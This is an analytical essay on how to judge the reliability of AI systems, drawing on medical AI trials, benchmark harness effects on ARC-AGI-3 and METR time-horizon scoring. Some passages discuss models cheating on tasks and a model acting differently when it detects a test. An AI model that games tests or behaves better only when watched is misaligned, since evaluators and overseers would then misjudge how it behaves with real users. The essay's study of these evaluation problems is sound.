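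In practice a doctor and a program often reach a diagnosis together. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, therefore apply computational reliabilism to the pair. A pair shows complementarity if it makes fewer errors than either the person or the program alone. They treat past complementarity as one indicator that the pair's way of working is reliable, but acknowledge its limits. If the doctor alone is right 55 per cent of the time, the program 58 per cent and the pair 60 per cent, the pair shows complementarity but is still not reliable. A good overall result can also hide a group of patients for whom the pair does worse than the program alone. Finally, nobody can calculate these figures until the correct diagnoses are known, which is too late to help the patient being diagnosed.

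### Being right in nearby cases

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, thinks that reliability is not enough. He discusses a program for detecting covid-19 from chest X-rays, which DeGrave and colleagues studied in 2021. Its training images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, and it had partly learned to tell the collections apart, for example by the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. When the researchers combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from covid patients' X-rays, the program did worse. Vandenburgh says a hospital should not rely on such a program even if it did well in practice, because it would be getting the right answer for the wrong reason.

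He argues that people should believe a program's outputs only if they can know that the outputs are correct. He takes knowledge to require safety, which here means that the output is also true in nearby cases where the program gives it. Unlike Buijsman, he doesn't think we can tell which cases are nearby from how similar their inputs are. If a patient stood a few centimetres to the left, many pixels would change but little else would, as with the school bus turned on its side. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the program would get the same input as it gets from the sick patient, but in a very different situation.

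Vandenburgh suggests instead that a possibility is nearby if it is likely enough, given the program's output. If a program mistakes SARS for covid, its covid diagnoses are safe where SARS is very rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients even the correct ones are unsafe, because any patient with that diagnosis could easily have had SARS. For the same reason, he doesn't require complete resistance to trickery. People can't tell a zebra from a cleverly painted mule, but they can still know that an animal in an ordinary zoo is a zebra. Similarly, a hospital whose program would fail on doctored images can protect its image store instead of improving the program.

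This suggestion has trouble with many kinds of error that are each rare but add up to a large share of diagnoses. Suppose a possibility counts as nearby only if its probability is at least 5 per cent. If the program also mistakes 20 other diseases for covid, and each accounts for 1 per cent of its covid diagnoses, then none of the 20 is nearby. Every diagnosis counts as safe, although one in five is wrong. Vandenburgh could treat the 20 as a single possibility, "some disease other than covid", but then safety depends on how finely we describe the possibilities, much as reliability depended on how finely we described the process.

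Safety also has the same trouble with mathematics that reliability had with Nelson's belief. Suppose someone asks a language model for 17 × 26 and it correctly answers 442. The model might have answered 432 if she had written the numbers as words, but 442 still counts as safe because it could not have been false. To detect the fault, we have to look at how the model would answer the same question worded differently.

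A test that uses only one wording of each question can't show whether a model's success depends on the wording. Imagine two models that each answer 100 questions in five different wordings and get 80 right in every wording, so that a test using any one of the wordings would give them the same score. The first model gets the same 80 questions right each time. The second gets every question right in four wordings and wrong in the fifth, and the wording it fails on varies from question to question. A user of the first model can learn which questions to ask it, but a user of the second can't count on any particular answer unless she knows how her wording affects it.

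### Testing programs as we test drugs

Doctors have long prescribed drugs that nobody fully understands, because randomised controlled trials, which use chance to decide who gets the treatment, have found that patients benefit. London (2019) proposed treating medical AI the same way. Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* examines his comparison and describes a trial of this kind, with 80,033 women who came for breast screening. Two human readers examined the scans of one group, while one reader and an AI system examined those of the other. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection and a much lighter workload for the staff who had the system. A hospital learns more from a trial like this than from a score on stored images, because the trial tests the system together with the people who use it.

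Ratti and Zuchowski want to borrow an account of what drug trials discover, though they don't think the trials' methods can be transferred to AI unchanged. On this account, which comes from Kimmelman and London, a chemical is not a treatment by itself, because it helps only at certain doses, on a certain schedule, and in certain patients. Researchers gradually find the limits beyond which it stops being useful, and a doctor then judges whether her patient falls within them. Drug trials are therefore a careful way of finding and recording the conditions in which a drug is reliable.

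The comparison with drug trials fails in several places, and Genin and Grote identify most of them in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (2021). In a good drug trial, the doctors don't know which patients are getting the drug. But a doctor will almost certainly notice that a program is advising her, and she may work harder to beat it or relax and leave the work to it. In a 2020 trial, Wang and colleagues tried to hide whether doctors performing colonoscopies had real help by giving the comparison group alerts from a sham system, which marked bubbles and other harmless things. Genin and Grote point out that the sham alerts distract doctors, so comparing the real system with the sham one tends to make the real one look more helpful than it is.

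A program's effect also depends on who uses it. In a 2020 study of skin cancer diagnosis by Tschandl and colleagues, less experienced doctors often accepted a program's advice when it contradicted their own diagnosis, even if they had been very confident, and they benefited considerably. Experienced doctors gained little, and in the rare cases where they gave up a confident diagnosis, the program tended to mislead them. Yet several of the trials that Genin and Grote reviewed had only four, six or eight doctors. If three of six doctors are senior and researchers give the program to three of the six at random, there is a one in ten chance that all the senior doctors end up in the same group. Even a trial with thousands of patients may therefore test very few doctors. Genin and Grote recommend deciding at random for each patient whether the doctor uses the program, so that researchers can compare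 each doctor's results with and without it.

Helping doctors find more disease doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. The system in Wang's trial helped doctors find more small growths, but researchers disagree about whether finding these does much to prevent cancer, and treating them can do harm. A model's knowledge of a task can also be of little use to people doing it. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which novices working in a physical laboratory gained no significant benefit from using language models. A model's score on written questions about laboratory work would not have shown whether it helped the novices, because they also had to do the physical work. The trial used models from mid-2025, and failing to find a significant benefit doesn't prove that there was none.

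Most importantly, developers keep updating programs after their trials, whereas a pill stays the same. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. Two hospitals that start with the same program can also end up with different versions if each updates its own copy. Users learn from experience when to rely on a program, and research Hatherley cites found that an update can make users and program together perform much worse until the users adjust. The users change too, and Genin and Grote worry that junior doctors who rely on a program may never become as skilled as the doctors who took part in its trial.

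### One model and two harnesses

A language model can't take most tests by itself. It needs a harness, a program that passes it the questions, carries out its choices and controls what it can see of its earlier work. The harness can have an enormous effect on the model's score. In September 2026 ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The report gives the model's scores for two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works on a problem before it acts.

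| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

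The best-known figures from these runs, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort levels as well as different harnesses. The harness makes a difference of about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Scores vary with effort by 45 points under the Standard harness but by only 3 under the other. Changing one setting at a time and adding the results would therefore not have predicted the effect of changing both. Similarly, tiredness might hardly affect the bird-watcher at noon but ruin her judgement at dusk.

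OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support this finding.

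Comparing scores from different set-ups can make progress look larger than it is. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW in its own coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The lower figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

### What counts as a success

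These percentages measure how efficiently a player acts compared with people, not the share of games solved. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. This is why ARC Prize can say that humans can solve every game while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48 per cent. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

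Scoring made an even greater difference when METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

The right way to score cheating depends on what someone wants to know. A customer who needs working software gets nothing from a program written only to pass the tests, so she should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know whether the model could have done the task honestly learns little from a run in which it didn't try, and might leave that run out. Counting cheating as success makes sense only for someone who wants to know how often the model can pass. A figure calculated for one of these purposes would badly mislead a person who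 had another in mind.

### Being tested as a condition

People often behave differently when they know that someone is watching, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Genin and Grote point out that it can spoil a trial's predictions even when it affects both groups equally, since the doctors' extra care may disappear once the researchers leave. A language model would raise the same problem if its behaviour depended, even without any intention to deceive, on signs that distinguish a test from ordinary use. Test questions may be tidier than real ones, for example, and the model's output could depend on that tidiness as the covid program's output depended on the space above patients' shoulders.

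Suppose a model treats a share h of test cases as tests, and mistakes a share q of real cases for tests. Its success rate is a when it treats a case as a test and b when it doesn't, wherever the case comes from. Then

test score − success rate in use = (h − q)(a − b)

For example, testers may want to know how often a model obeys a rule against opening private files. If it obeys 99 per cent of the time when it treats a case as a test and 90 per cent of the time otherwise, and if h is 80 per cent and q is 10 per cent, it will obey 97.2 per cent of the time in the test and 90.9 per cent of the time in use. It will therefore break the rule more than three times as often in use as in the test.

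This is why being tested counts as a condition in its own right, like dusk for the bird-watcher. Researchers can study birds at dusk, but they can't test how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, because the test changes that condition. A larger test doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the 97.2 per cent, which is the wrong figure.

According to the formula, the gap disappears if h equals q, even if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Testers can try to achieve this by making their cases indistinguishable from real requests. Genin and Grote similarly propose having a person in another room sometimes supply a doctor's alerts, so that she can't tell whether a human or a machine is helping her. Testers can also mark a random sample of the model's ordinary work afterwards. The model then has no test to detect, but somebody needs permission to see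 the work and a way to find out the right answers.

### Narrow abilities or poor conditions

If a model's score falls from 98 to 17.5 per cent when the harness changes, the model may have only narrow abilities that depend on particular conditions. Or it may have a broad ability that poor conditions conceal, just as a pianist can't show her ability on a flight without a piano.

For the games, the second reading has better support. A person who forgot her plans after every move and had only brief notes to go on would also play badly, but we would not conclude that she couldn't learn games. Restoring her memory would not tell her how any game works. OpenAI also says that it trains its models with the better settings and uses the same settings in its products, which is a reason to prefer them that doesn't depend on the score. Graham might call them the model's normal conditions. Still, OpenAI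 looked for these settings because it was unhappy with the score, and companies are less likely to investigate a harness that inflates their models' scores.

ARC Prize reasonably argues for keeping the Standard harness because it believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and because using one harness for every model makes the comparison fair. It also cautions against reading too much into the high scores. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Astra's results therefore support the word "broad" only in the sense of covering many unfamiliar games.

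The first reading fits the covid program better. To the extent that the program relied on differences between two collections of X-rays, better conditions would not reveal a hidden ability to recognise the disease. But it was built for one task, so we can learn little from its faults about a model like Astra.

Defenders of a broad ability must also accept that some failures count against it, or they could blame every failure on the harness. They could fix the settings in advance and then try the model on new kinds of work. If poor memory was the obstacle, the two settings should help with many long tasks, such as planning an experiment or sorting out a legal dispute, and make little difference to short ones. If the ability is narrow, the settings should mostly help with games like those the engineers used to choose them.

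Researchers could also impose the handicap on people, by having them play in short sessions with a new player taking over each time from the last one's notes. If human scores collapsed too, the model's low score under the Standard harness would be weak evidence about how broad its ability is. With the model's memory restored, researchers could change details that should not matter, such as the wording of a question or the names in it. If the model still failed unpredictably, the missing memory could not be the cause. These tests might give different results for different abilities, since a model could be good at learning games in general but able to read X-rays from only one hospital.

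### What a reliability claim should state

Ratti and Zuchowski propose that developers of a medical program record the circumstances in which it works, how they measured its performance, and what it is for. They draw on reporting guidelines for medical AI, which cover such things as who should use the program, where its data came from and how good its inputs must be. The results for language models suggest that a claim of reliability should also identify the harness, the effort setting and the treatment of cheating. The table applies a fuller list to Astra's score and to an imaginary program for reading eye photographs.

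| What to state | Astra's 62.7 per cent | An eye program's 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Learning unfamiliar games without instructions | Reporting whether a patient has diabetic retinopathy |
| Population of cases | ARC Prize's Semi-Private games | Adults at the region's clinics, with the share of dim photographs |
| Set-up | Standard harness, maximum effort | Type of camera, who takes the photograph, who reads the report |
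| Scoring | Actions used, compared with people who finished the level | Agreement with specialists, given separately for positive and negative reports |
| Date | September 2026, and the version of the model | Month of the test, and the version of the program |
| Signs that the conditions no longer hold | A new version of the model or harness, or a different kind of task | A new camera, more unusable photographs, or too many errors in a monthly check |

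Without the first four items, nobody can tell what the percentage is a percentage of. The date matters because both the program and its surroundings change. For the last item, a clinic has to decide beforehand how many errors are too many, or it will be tempted to explain away each bad month.

Suppose a specialist checks 50 randomly chosen reports from the eye program each month, and the clinic investigates whenever 11 or more are wrong. If the program is still right 90 per cent of the time, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about one month in a hundred. If its reliability has fallen to 75 per cent, the check will trigger one in about three months out of four. Staff can notice some signs of trouble sooner, without a specialist. In the Thai clinics that tried a program of this kind, they could see that it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. But if the photographs look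 the same and only the right answers have changed, the clinic will have to rely on the monthly check.
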